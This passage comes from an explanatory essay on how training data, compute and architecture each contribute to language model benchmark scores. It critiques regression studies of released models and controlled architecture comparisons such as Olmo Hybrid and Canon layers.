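Many benchmarks no longer come with a training set, and a developer may have used private practice data that nobody else can match. An earlier version of the original study, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), acknowledges that this could be hard to correct for.

The choice of fine-tuning dataset, even among suitable ones, can change the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points across the datasets. The original study used hundreds of times more examples, which may reduce this problem, but the variation is a good reason to try a second dataset.

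Wang and Heckel propose a method that needs only one example with a known answer. The model first practises on that example with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It then practises on the benchmark's questions without seeing the answers. It answers each question 32 times and is rewarded for answers that match its most common one. Changing the initial example altered the MATH-500 score by less than a point. For one small model on GSM8K, the whole procedure took 6.6 times as long as an ordinary test, while fine-tuning on a large dataset took 32 times as long.

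Practising on the test questions could fit the model to those particular questions. Wang and Heckel checked for this by letting models practise on half of MATH-500 and testing them on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly equal.

The first step can be essential on an unfamiliar task. On a medical diagnosis benchmark, a model that skipped it learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases, because giving the same answer every time guarantees agreement. The method also does not suit code, because agreement is a poor guide to whether a program works.

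### Reasoning models

All the models in the original study predate July 2024, so none had the long reinforcement learning on reasoning problems that became common later. Wang and Heckel tested whether some of the gains from such training also come from practice on the test task. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that other researchers had trained further for reasoning. The trained versions' published scores were an average of 27 points higher than the base model's. After Wang and Heckel applied their procedure to every model, the gap almost disappeared.

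Results were similar for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. On MATH-500, the base model rose from 0.6 to 40.5, while a version trained for reasoning fell from 50.0 to 46.3, so the gap shrank from 49 points to 6. The base model's initial score of 0.6 probably reflects the format of its answers more than its mathematical ability.

These comparisons probably overstate how much of the gain came from practice. The uncorrected scores come from the models' original papers, while the corrected scores come from Wang and Heckel's own tests, which may have used different prompts. Their procedure is also a form of reasoning training, so it may teach the base model some of what the other versions had already learned. Leaked questions could also affect the MATH-500 results. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the benchmark's questions word for word, and reinforcement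 learning might make memorised answers easier to produce.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from the outputs of the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, did stay ahead of the base model after the correction. Wang and Heckel conclude that distillation from a strong teacher can improve reasoning beyond familiarity with the task. Equal practice therefore does not remove every effect of training data.

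## Correcting for data statistically across many released models

Giving every model the same practice requires fine-tuning all of them and deals with only one effect of training data. An analyst can instead run a regression, without training any models. The analyst collects scores, training compute and published details for many released models, then estimates how much each factor adds to the score when the others stay the same. This can correct for data only if the regression includes a good measure of the data.

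### The bias from leaving data out

Suppose that a model's score depends on its compute C, its architecture A and the quality of its data Q:

score = a + b log₁₀ C + gA + dQ + noise.

A is 1 for models with a new architecture and 0 for the rest. A tenfold increase in compute adds b points, the new architecture adds g, and one unit of data quality adds d. Data quality may also differ between the architectures and rise with compute:

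Q = q + r log₁₀ C + pA + unrelated variation.

Here p is the difference in data quality between the two architectures at equal compute, and r is the improvement in data that goes with ten times the compute. An analyst with no measure of Q has to use compute and architecture alone. Substituting the second formula into the first gives the result of that regression:

score = (a + dq) + (b + dr) log₁₀ C + (g + dp) A + noise.

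The estimated effect of the architecture is g + dp instead of g. The extra term, dp, is omitted-variable bias. It is zero only if data quality doesn't affect scores or is the same on average for both architectures at equal compute.

Suppose b = 8, g = 1, d = 5, p = 0.8 and, for now, r = 0. The new architecture seems to be worth 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5 points, a compute multiplier of 10^(5/8) ≈ 4.2. Its real contribution is 1 point, a multiplier of 10^(1/8) ≈ 1.3.

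Adding more models does not correct the estimate. If the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, 50 models of each architecture give a 95% interval of about 3.4 to 6.6 points. With 5,000 of each, the interval narrows to 4.8–5.2 but is still centered on the wrong value.

The estimated effect of scale has the same problem, because developers may take more care over the data for their most expensive models. If r is 0.6, the regression estimate for a tenfold increase in compute is 8 + 5 × 0.6 = 11 points. A developer who trains with ten times the compute on data of the same quality will gain only 8 points.

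An imperfect measure of data quality removes only part of the bias. Let λ be the measure's reliability, which is the share of its variation among models with the same compute and architecture that reflects real differences in quality. The estimate for the architecture is then g + dp(1 − λ).

| Measure of data quality in the regression | Apparent gain from the architecture | Apparent compute multiplier |
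|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 points | 4.2 |
| Reliability of 60% | 2.6 points | 2.1 |
| Exact | 1.0 point | 1.3 |

Even with an exact measure of the data, its effect is hard to separate from the architecture's when the two nearly always change together. If their correlation is 0.9, including both in the regression makes the standard error of the architecture's effect 2.3 times as large. With 50 models of each kind, the interval would run from about −2.7 to 4.7 points, so the estimate would no longer be biased but would be too imprecise to show whether the architecture helps.

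An analyst with no measure of data can still calculate how much bias would explain the whole result. In this example, data would have to account for a 5-point difference. Nvidia's tests of web corpora at 8 billion parameters produced average gaps of up to 7 points, so the analyst could not rule that out.

### Developer effects in 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, ran a large regression of this kind. It covers 809 models without special training for reasoning, released between October 2022 and March 2025. The outcome is the score y on MMLU Pro, corrected for guessing and converted to log-odds:

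ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ C + period effect + developer effect + residual.

Log-odds account for the fact that a score can't rise above 100%. The period effect captures progress shared by all developers, and the developer effect captures a company's average advantage at equal compute. The residual is what remains for an individual model. The estimate of β was 0.79, so a tenfold increase in compute is associated with an increase of 0.79 in log-odds.

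Compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and the period about 7%. The remaining 47% was unexplained. Among 122 models from ten major developers, compute's share was 45%. These figures come from a Shapley decomposition, which adds the factors to the regression in every order and averages the improvement from each. This avoids an arbitrary choice of order when factors overlap, as compute and developer do, but it can't assign a share to a factor that the regression leaves out.

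Data quality is one such factor. Mertens and colleagues count high-quality datasets and teacher models as part of a developer's "secret sauce", so the developer effect includes a company's usual advantage in data. The residual includes differences in data between one company's models, and the period effect includes improvements that reach the whole field. If larger models also get better data, part of the benefit is attributed to compute. The 14% is therefore neither a minimum nor a maximum for the contribution of data.

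Dividing a developer effect by β and raising 10 to the result gives a compute multiplier relative to small developers outside the main group. The table shows these multipliers for the ten major developers.

| Developer | Effect in log-odds | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| Meta | 0.54 | 4.8 |
| Google | 0.63 | 6.2 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 0.67 | 7.0 |
| Anthropic | 0.74 | 8.7 |
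| OpenAI | 0.81 | 10.5 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 13.4 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 23 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 60.5 |
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 62 |

The effects for DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are not statistically significant. DeepSeek's estimated effect may also be too low, because the study puts DeepSeek V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, which matches 6ND with all 671 billion parameters. Only 37 billion are active for each token, and using that number gives 10^24.5 FLOP, about 18 times less.

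Microsoft's multiplier of 60.5 sounds larger than the difference in scores behind it. Its base-10 logarithm is 1.78, which corresponds to a gain of 1.78 × 0.79 ≈ 1.41 log-odds. That gain would raise a model's score, corrected for guessing, from 20% (log-odds of −1.39) to about 50% (log-odds of 0.02). This is a large improvement, but scores rise slowly with compute, so the multiplier is very high.

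Changing the data alone can produce a multiplier of about this size. When Nvidia replaced FineWeb-Edu with its best corpus, its 8-billion-parameter model's MMLU score rose from 42.9 to 59.0, an increase of 0.97 in log-odds after correcting for guessing. At a slope of 0.79, that increase would equal a compute multiplier of about 17, although the slope for MMLU may differ from the one for MMLU Pro.

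The multipliers also depend heavily on the slope. Mertens and colleagues estimated a slope of 1.10 for the major developers' smaller models and 0.47 for their larger ones. An advantage of 1.41 log-odds would be equivalent to 19 times the compute at the steeper slope and about 1,000 times at the flatter one. Developer effects are therefore safer to compare in log-odds than as multipliers.

Differences in compute efficiency within companies were nearly as large as those between them. With compute and period accounted for, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On the hardest problems in MATH, the spread was 186-fold. Differences in data could explain these gaps, but a fixed trait of the company, such as the skill of its engineers, could not. Later training could also explain them, since the study includes fine-tuned models and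 often has token counts only for pretraining.

### The models behind the highest multipliers

The study's appendix does not list the Microsoft models behind the figure of 60.5. The most likely candidates are the Phi models, Microsoft's main family of small open-weight models in those years, which are best known for their data. According to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), phi-1.5 was trained on about 20 billion tokens of new synthetic, textbook-style text and the 7 billion tokens used to train its predecessor. Only 6 billion of these tokens, all filtered code, were not written by a model.

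Microsoft's reports also credit data for later improvements. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-4 Technical Report*, describe "minimal changes" to the previous architecture and attribute phi-4's results to better data, the training curriculum and post-training. *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) lists better filtering, more mathematics and code, better synthetic text and a new data mixture as improvements over the previous small model. None of these reports isolates the effect of data well enough to explain the regression result, but they make a purely architectural explanation unlikely.

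Some of Microsoft's apparent efficiency also comes from other models' compute. Abdin and colleagues say that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, reports that phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on 9.8 trillion tokens, which implies 8.2 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute by the 6ND formula. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 25 times as much. The regression has no variable for a teacher model's compute, so the benefits of that compute are counted as Microsoft's efficiency.

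Nvidia's multiplier has a similar problem that is easier to trace. In the study, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, is the smallest model from a major developer to score at least 15% on MMLU Pro. Google's Flan UL2 had reached that threshold earlier with 10^23.1 FLOP, so the required compute seems to have fallen 50-fold.

But Nvidia made Minitron 4B from a larger model instead of training it from scratch, as *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2024) describes. Nvidia started with Nemotron-4 15B, which has 15.6 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens. It removed the parts that contributed least to the model's internal signals, leaving 4.2 billion parameters, and then trained the smaller model on 94 billion tokens to imitate the original's output probabilities.

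The compute for the three steps is roughly:

- original model: 6 × (15.6 × 10⁹) × (8 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP;
- original model's outputs during distillation: 2 × (15.6 × 10⁹) × (94 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²¹ FLOP;
- training of the smaller model: 6 × (4.2 × 10⁹) × (94 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP.

The last figure is the 10^21.4 in the regression. Including the original model's training raises the total more than 300-fold, to about six times the compute of Flan UL2. Pruning still saves compute for a company that already has the larger model. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that it reduced the compute needed to train a family of three models by a factor of 1.8. But the 50-fold reduction does not show that anyone can now train such a model from scratch with a fiftieth of the compute.

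Nvidia has used the same method on other companies' models. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) describes two models with about 4 billion parameters each, made from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with 94 billion tokens of further training. In a regression that counts only those tokens, the benefits of Meta's data and compute would look like the result of Nvidia's skill.

### Compute's share of frontier performance

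Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026) summarises as "explained by scale alone". The figure comes from applying the regression to the highest scorers in the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2 70B's score and 88% of GPT-4.5's. The change between the two models breaks down as follows.

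| Source of the change | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total, from 30.2% to 84.6% correct | +2.5 |

These results depend on an uncertain estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, which OpenAI has not disclosed. The study uses 10^27.6 FLOP, almost 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B. Epoch AI's estimate is 62 times lower, at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With Epoch's figure and the same slope, compute would contribute 1.5 log-odds, or about 60% of the gain, and the individual-model effect would change from clearly negative to about zero.

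Epoch AI's estimate is uncertain too. For several closed models, apparently including GPT-4.5, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Using such estimates in a regression of scores on compute is also circular. A model with unusually good data would score well and therefore receive a high compute estimate, so compute would appear to explain its score.

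The percentages also depend on the baseline from which compute is measured. The published coefficients reproduce both 77% and 88% with a baseline of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, far less than the training compute of any model in ordinary use. With a baseline of 10²² FLOP, compute would account for about 52% of Llama 2 70B's score and 81% of GPT-4.5's. The change between two models does not depend on the baseline, so it is the better figure to quote.

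A better compute estimate would not remove the bias from omitting data. Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 differ in training compute by 3.7 orders of magnitude in the study, so even a small bias in the slope has a large effect on the comparison between them. If 0.2 of the slope of 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute came from better data in larger models, compute's contribution to the difference between the two models would fall from 2.9 log-odds to 2.2.

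The appendix repeats the calculation with DeepSeek V3 as the final model, but the numbers are inconsistent. The listed total is 2.5 log-odds, the four components add up to 1.2, and the two scores differ by 1.8. The calculation is therefore not a useful check on the GPT-4.5 result. Compute plausibly matters a great deal at the frontier, but its exact share is much less certain than a range of 80 to 90% suggests.

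### Data and design features in 92 models

Liu and colleagues include the makeup of the pretraining data directly in their regression. They collected details of 92 base models from 2019 to 2024, with 11 million to 110 billion parameters. The features include the shares of web text, code, books, reference works and academic writing, as well as design choices such as the number of layers and the type of attention. For models with missing documentation, they added features estimated from text the models generated freely.

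Liu and colleagues combine many decision trees, each of which splits the models by a series of questions, such as whether code makes up more than 20% of the corpus. Trees can capture effects that rise and then fall, but they don't give a single coefficient for each feature. Liu and colleagues tested the method by fitting it to two thirds of the models and predicting the scores of the rest. The table shows the average error in points.

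| Benchmark | Always guessing the median score | Parameters and tokens only | With data and design features | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 16.9 | 9.5 | 6.9 | 28% |
| HellaSwag | 12.3 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 19% |
| GSM8K | 15.7 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 16% |
| HumanEval | 11.8 | 8.1 | 6.9 | 14% |
| MMLU, with five examples | 12.3 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 11% |

The smallest reduction was 3%, on the mathematics test MathQA. Most of the predictive power comes from scale, as expected when the largest model has 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Scale explains much less of the difference between two models with equal compute, so data and design should matter more there than these percentages suggest.

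Even with all the features, the predictions are too rough to correct a single comparison precisely. With an average error of 5.1 points on GSM8K, the predicted gap between two models would be off by about 7 points on average, if the errors are independent. If one model leads by 10 points and the method predicts a lead of 6 from the two models' data and design, the remaining 4 points could easily be prediction error.

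The clearest pattern was that models with more than about 20 to 25% code in their pretraining data did better on HumanEval but worse on language tasks such as LAMBADA and HellaSwag. A share of 15 to 25% seemed to balance the two. Models whose generated text looked more like web pages tended to do worse on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

Liu and colleagues tested both patterns by training models with 460 million parameters on different mixtures. The results mostly agreed with the regression. About 8% code was best for language reasoning alone, and 15 to 25% was a reasonable compromise. On TruthfulQA, the loss was slightly lower with 50% web text than with 30%, contrary to the predicted trend. Each run used only 10 billion tokens, a tenth of its planned schedule, so the best share of code could differ for a large model trained to completion.

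### Why the results are associations

A regression can predict scores accurately without identifying what causes them. Developers who use a lot of code may also use better filters or more synthetic exercises. The code share would then help predict HumanEval scores even if part of the gain came from the exercises, and a developer who added only code would gain less than the regression predicts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that causal claims would need experiments.

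Their estimates for architecture have the same problem. In a separate check for publication bias, they compared models with and without certain designs while controlling for parameters and tokens. The corrected differences were about 1.5 points for rotary position embeddings, which encode word order; 2.3 points for RMSNorm, which keeps signals at a steady scale; and 3.4 points for grouped-query attention, which saves memory by sharing work between attention heads. All three designs became common as data were also improving, and this check did not control for the data mixture. The estimates therefore have the form g + dp, and the real effects could be smaller.

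The regression also leaves out mixture-of-experts models and models without attention, so it can't be used to estimate how much of the gap between Olmo 3 and Falcon Mamba comes from architecture.

**Missing documentation.** Missing data details can bias the results even if the method accepts incomplete rows. Suppose an analyst fills in a model's undisclosed code share with the average, 10%, when the real share is 30%. The regression will attribute the model's strong HumanEval score to another measured feature, perhaps a newer type of attention. Dropping the model would avoid this error, but developers may be more secretive about their best data, so the remaining sample could contain too few models with excellent corpora.

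Controlling for broad data categories has a similar weakness, because corpora with the same domain shares can differ greatly in quality. In the earlier formula, domain shares are a measure of data quality with low reliability, so controlling for them leaves much of the bias.

The 92 models include 17 from the Pythia family and 11 from Salesforce's CodeGen family, so they are less varied than 92 unrelated models would be. If some Pythia models are in the fitting set and others are in the test set, the trees can use the data mixture to identify the family and predict the test models' scores from those of their relatives. This would reduce the prediction error even if the mixture had no effect on scores. Holding out whole families would be a stricter test.

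Liu and colleagues repeated their comparison with 50 random seeds and found p-values as low as 3 × 10⁻²². The repetitions show that the improvement doesn't depend on a lucky split, but because they all use the same 92 models, they provide little evidence of how well the method would work on new model families.

The sample of Mertens and colleagues has much closer relatives, since 770 of its entries derive from only 211 base models. If each base model had the same number of versions, the effective number of independent models would be

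n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of entries, m the number per base model and ρ the correlation between versions. With m = 3.65 and an assumed correlation of 0.7, the 770 entries would carry about as much information as 270 unrelated models. Mertens and colleagues group their standard errors by developer, which allows for some of this dependence. But it works poorly for the effect of a single developer, because that effect rests on just one group. The small standard errors for Microsoft and Nvidia are probably too optimistic.

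*Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* treats the base model as a confounder shared by its fine-tuned versions and controls for it. This makes sense for studying the effects of later training, but it can't reveal the effect of pretraining data, because all versions of a base model have the same pretraining.

### What released models show about scale

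Observational data are better suited to the more modest question of how high models with a given amount of compute have scored so far. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied about 7,000 models, most of which had been trained further after pretraining. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted a curve intended to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of pretraining compute. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves reached 56% on MMLU Pro and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

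They then checked whether curves fitted to older models also held for newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU Pro, the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The average error across all six was 2.2 points. A flat line that ignored compute had an average error of 3.6 points, so including compute improved the result only moderately by this measure.

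The curve for mathematics kept shifting as newer models were released. In a related analysis by model size, the estimated limit for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems between the earliest and latest releases, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU Pro. Estimates of the compute needed for a given mathematics score can therefore become outdated quickly. Better data and later training may both have contributed to the rise, and the analysis does not separate their effects.

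Zhang and colleagues also found that base models trained with more compute often scored below those trained with less. The upper limit of scores for post-trained models rose much more steadily with compute. A curve through the best results is less sensitive to models with poor data, because those models fall below it. But the curve reflects the data and methods developers had, so a developer with a worse corpus should not expect to reach it.

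An analyst can estimate the effect of scale with the data held fixed by comparing models within a family trained on the same corpus. The Pythia models in Liu and colleagues' sample come in nine sizes, and comparing them removes the bias that arises when larger models have better data. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) cautions that each family has its own scaling coefficients, so predictions from one family may not hold for another. Models in a family usually share an architecture too, so comparing them can't show what a different architecture would have achieved on the same data.

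## Testing an architecture with the data held fixed

A regression across released models can adjust for training data only where developers have described it. An experimenter can instead train two architectures on the same data, so that any performance gap beyond noise comes from the architecture or from some other difference in the training recipe. *Physics of Language Models* estimates that training one 8-billion-parameter model on 1 trillion tokens takes about 40,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H200s and costs roughly $100,000.

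### The procedure

1. Train both models on the same corpus with the same tokenizer and the same order of data. Sharing the order also reduces noise, because an unusually hard stretch of text raises both models' losses at once.
2. Match parameters and compute, and check memory and training speed as well.
3. Search for the best learning rate separately for each architecture.
4. Repeat the runs with several seeds.
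5. Use models large enough, and train them long enough, for a difference to appear.
6. Test the models before mid-training, instruction training or reinforcement learning, which add differences of their own.

Matching models is hard because swapping one type of layer for another usually changes several quantities at once. Olmo Hybrid's recurrent layers use Gated DeltaNet, which corrects a fixed-size memory as each token arrives. When Merrill and colleagues first put these layers into Olmo 3's design, the model grew from 6.8 to 7.7 billion parameters and trained about 4% more slowly. Removing two of the 32 heads (parallel units within each layer) reduced it to 7.0 billion, and it then trained slightly faster than Olmo 3.

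Published designs can also differ in ways that have little to do with the idea under test. Gated linear attention is a simpler recurrent layer than Gated DeltaNet, but in their usual software versions, Gated DeltaNet also has 1.5 times the recurrent memory and parameters per recurrent layer. *Physics of Language Models* gives both designs the same memory and the same split of parameters before comparing them.

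Using one learning rate for both architectures favours whichever architecture the rate suits better. Research on optimisers shows how much tuning can matter. *Physics of Language Models* cites a study of new optimisers whose inventors had claimed they saved 29–50% of training. Against well-tuned baselines, one major class of them saved at most 9% at 1.2 billion parameters.

The number of seeds depends on the size of the effect. To detect a true gap of δ points four times out of five, each architecture needs about

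n = 16σ² / δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. If σ is 0.4 points on an average of many benchmarks and the true gap is 0.8 points, n is 4. At 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens, those eight runs would cost about $800,000, so experimenters usually economise on seeds.

### Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid

The comparison of Olmo 3 7B with Olmo Hybrid is one of the largest of this kind, with nearly 6 trillion tokens of pretraining for each model. Olmo Hybrid reached Olmo 3's loss on Common Crawl text with 35% fewer tokens and its MMLU score with 49% fewer. These savings give two different compute multipliers:

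1 / (1 − 0.35) ≈ 1.5 for loss,

1 / (1 − 0.49) ≈ 2.0 for MMLU.

Olmo Hybrid has 3% more parameters, so each token takes slightly more compute by the 6ND formula, which lowers the second figure to about 1.9. In *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, published on Interconnects, Nathan Lambert, who led the model's post-training, describes the gain as about twofold, which matches MMLU but not loss. Both figures are correct, but a claim about a multiplier should name the measure used.

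The table shows Olmo Hybrid's lead in points at three stages of training. A negative number means that Olmo 3 scored higher.

| Tasks | After the main stage | After mid-training | After training on long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Code | −2.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Multiple choice, science | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| Questions with free answers | −1.7 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
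| MMLU Pro (held out) | 4.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| LBPP, programming (held out) | −3.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

Olmo Hybrid's leads on multiple-choice questions persist throughout, and they are much larger than the differences between seeds that Madaan and colleagues measured at this size. Before mid-training, however, it scored lower on both the main code tasks and the held-out programming test, so a compute multiplier based on code would have been below 1 at that point. With only one full-size run of each architecture, it is hard to tell whether the lower code scores reflect a real weakness.

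Merrill and colleagues call the comparison "largely clean", but several differences remain. Olmo Hybrid's main stage used the improved data mixture from the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, not the one used for Olmo 3 7B. Its learning rate also followed a smooth cosine curve, while Olmo 3 7B's followed an irregular schedule. The team saw similar trends in early trials with the original 7B mixture, so the data probably doesn't explain all of Olmo Hybrid's lead. But those trials covered only the beginning of training, so the better mixture could still explain part of it.

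The training differs further in mid-training, where Olmo Hybrid used twice the batch size and a lightly filtered mixture, in addition to its extra tokens and merged runs. Its code score went from 2.5 points behind to 0.8 points ahead during this stage, and we can't tell from the table how much of that change came from the architecture.

Long prompts give a clearer example of a headline result that includes the effect of a second change. On RULER with prompts of about 64,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored 70.9 and the released Olmo Hybrid scored 85.0, but the two models were adapted to long text with different methods. When Merrill and colleagues adapted Olmo Hybrid with Olmo 3's method, it scored 76.9. So 6.0 points of the 14.1-point lead remain when the method is the same, and the other 8.1 come from changing the method, although the new method may work well only because of the recurrent layers.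 The 6.0 points also don't isolate the effect of the architecture, because Olmo Hybrid had twice as much training on long documents.

### The smaller, fully matched runs

Merrill and colleagues also ran a stricter experiment with models of about 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained a transformer, a purely recurrent model and a hybrid on identical data with identical optimiser settings. Each run yielded results at five training lengths, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. They fitted the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to each architecture's results.

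When every constant could vary, the uncertainty was too large to separate the architectures. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the constant B, which sets the penalty for having too few tokens, was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. If the other constants were equal, the number of tokens the transformer needs for each token the hybrid needs would be

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8.

The exponent 1/0.22 is about 4.5, so a small error in B becomes a large error in the multiplier. The 95% intervals for B are 88.7–102.0 and 80.2–87.1, and taking opposite ends gives multipliers from 1.1 to 3.0. The team's own projection for 7 billion parameters, in which the other constants also differ, is 1.7, fairly close to the 1.5 measured on loss for the full-size models.

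The same optimiser settings can suit one architecture better than another. Merrill and colleagues built all the models on Olmo 3's configuration, so any mismatch probably hurts the recurrent models more than the transformer. Tuning each model separately could have increased the hybrid's lead.

Even matched runs can lead to the wrong conclusion if the models are too small. The team also tested a hybrid with Mamba2 layers in place of Gated DeltaNet. It scored lower bits per byte than the transformer on the correct answers to benchmark questions, which is better, at all six sizes up to 760 million parameters. At 1 billion, the transformer was ahead, with 0.682 against the hybrid's 0.698. If the team had stopped at 760 million, they would have chosen the wrong architecture for a larger model, unless the 1-billion result was due to chance.

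The experiment also can't show why Gated DeltaNet helps. Merrill and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, a hybrid can solve problems that neither a transformer nor a recurrent network can solve alone, such as tracking which variable points to which entry in a long list. They propose that this ability makes training more efficient. But that ability depends on a setting that allows negative eigenvalues in the memory update, and models without it scaled about as well, so some other property of the layers may be responsible.

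### What happened after pretraining

The hybrid's advantage became much less consistent after later training. Merrill and colleagues applied most of Olmo 3's instruction recipe, with small changes to the reasoning data. At the final stage, which trains on preferences between pairs of answers, Olmo Hybrid led by 4.5 points on MMLU and 13.0 on AlpacaEval, a test of chat responses, but trailed by 12.0 on the reasoning set BBH and 13.4 on AIME 2024.

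Lambert's best guess is that the two base models learn differently enough to need different teacher models. Stronger models generated most of the early post-training data, and the team had developed its post-training recipe for transformers. If he is right, the scores partly measure how well the recipe suits each architecture.

The software that runs the models can also affect their scores. Merrill and colleagues found that Olmo Hybrid's scores dropped sharply unless they changed two settings in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. They suspect that small rounding errors build up in the recurrent memory. An evaluator who used the default settings would have blamed the architecture for a software problem. Evaluators can check for this with little extra work by running the same model in two programs or at higher numerical precision.

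### Canon layers

*Physics of Language Models* controls more of the recipe across its 64 runs, which include transformers and three kinds of purely recurrent model. Each configuration trains at its two or three best learning rates, although there are no repeated seeds. The main change under test, the Canon layer, lets each token draw directly on the three tokens before it. If h_t is the list of numbers that represents token t inside the network, the layer computes

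h′_t = h_t + w₀h_t + w₁h_(t−1) + w₂h_(t−2) + w₃h_(t−3),

with a separate learned weight for each number in the list. Canon layers sit at four points in each block of the network and add at most 0.15% to a transformer's parameters. The table compares transformers with and without them.

| Parameters and tokens | Average of 13 tasks, plain | Average with Canon | MMLU gain | Fewer tokens to reach the plain model's final MMLU score |
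|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion, 1 trillion | 57.7 | 58.9 | 2.5 | 25.5% |
| 1.3 billion, 2 trillion | 57.7 | 58.7 | 1.3 | 36.7% |
| 3 billion, 1 trillion | 62.3 | 63.8 | 2.9 | 32.0% |
| 8 billion, 1 trillion | 66.9 | 67.7 | 1.8 | 27.7% |

In every row, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average than the best run without them. At matched learning rates, the run with Canon layers had the higher average in all eight pairs. If the layers made no difference and the pairs were independent, that would happen once in 256 times. The pairs are not fully independent because runs of the same size share a seed, but the consistency is still good evidence that the layers help.

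An earlier paper in the series found no clear benefit from Canon layers in ordinary pretraining, using 1.3-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens. Most other differences between architectures were also too small to distinguish from the variation between seeds. The later runs used at least ten times as many tokens and a better corpus, so *Physics of Language Models* cannot identify which change made the benefit visible. A null result from a small experiment may therefore mean only that the experiment was not sensitive enough to detect a difference.

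The Canon transformers also apply rotary position encoding to only a quarter of the usual dimensions, so the measured gain is the combined effect of this change and the Canon layers. The two changes make sense together because Canon layers also provide some position information.

The saving in tokens also overstates the saving in training time. At 8 billion parameters, using 27.7% fewer tokens means a multiplier of about 1.4. With the original, unoptimised software, each training step took about 13% longer, which would reduce the multiplier to 1.2. More recent software cuts the extra time to 2–3% and restores most of the gain.

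### Architecture, training and data on one scale

At 8 billion parameters, Canon layers raise the average score on 13 tasks by 0.8 points, while Nvidia compared corpora by their average score on ten tasks. *Physics of Language Models* also reports its models' results on those ten tasks, so all the gaps can be compared on nearly the same scale. Every model in the table has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens.

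| Change | Average before | Average after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's best corpus instead of FineWeb-Edu | 53.2 | 60.1 | 6.9 |
| Nvidia's best corpus instead of DCLM | 57.0 | 60.1 | 3.1 |
| The plain transformer of *Physics of Language Models* instead of Nvidia's | 60.1 | 62.6 | 2.5 |
| Canon layers | 62.6 | 63.6 | 1.0 |

Someone who compared a Canon transformer trained on FineWeb-Edu with a plain one trained on Nvidia's corpus would probably conclude that Canon layers are harmful.

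*Physics of Language Models* credits its baseline transformer's 2.5-point lead over Nvidia's to careful tuning, but tuning may not explain all of it. Nvidia's training text also included code, papers and books, whereas *Physics of Language Models* trained only on the high-quality web corpus. The comparison also relies on Nvidia's own test results, because its checkpoints are not available for retesting. The gap is still a good reason to retrain the baseline instead of copying a published score, since comparing the Canon transformer with Nvidia's score would have raised the apparent gain from 1.0 point to 3.5.

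The baseline also affects comparisons between recurrent layers. Without Canon layers, an improved Gated DeltaNet scored up to 1.1 points higher than an improved gated linear attention on the 13-task average. With Canon layers in both, their scores were within 0.3 points at every size. *Physics of Language Models* concludes that much of what the more complicated Gated DeltaNet layer adds may be a way of mixing neighbouring tokens.

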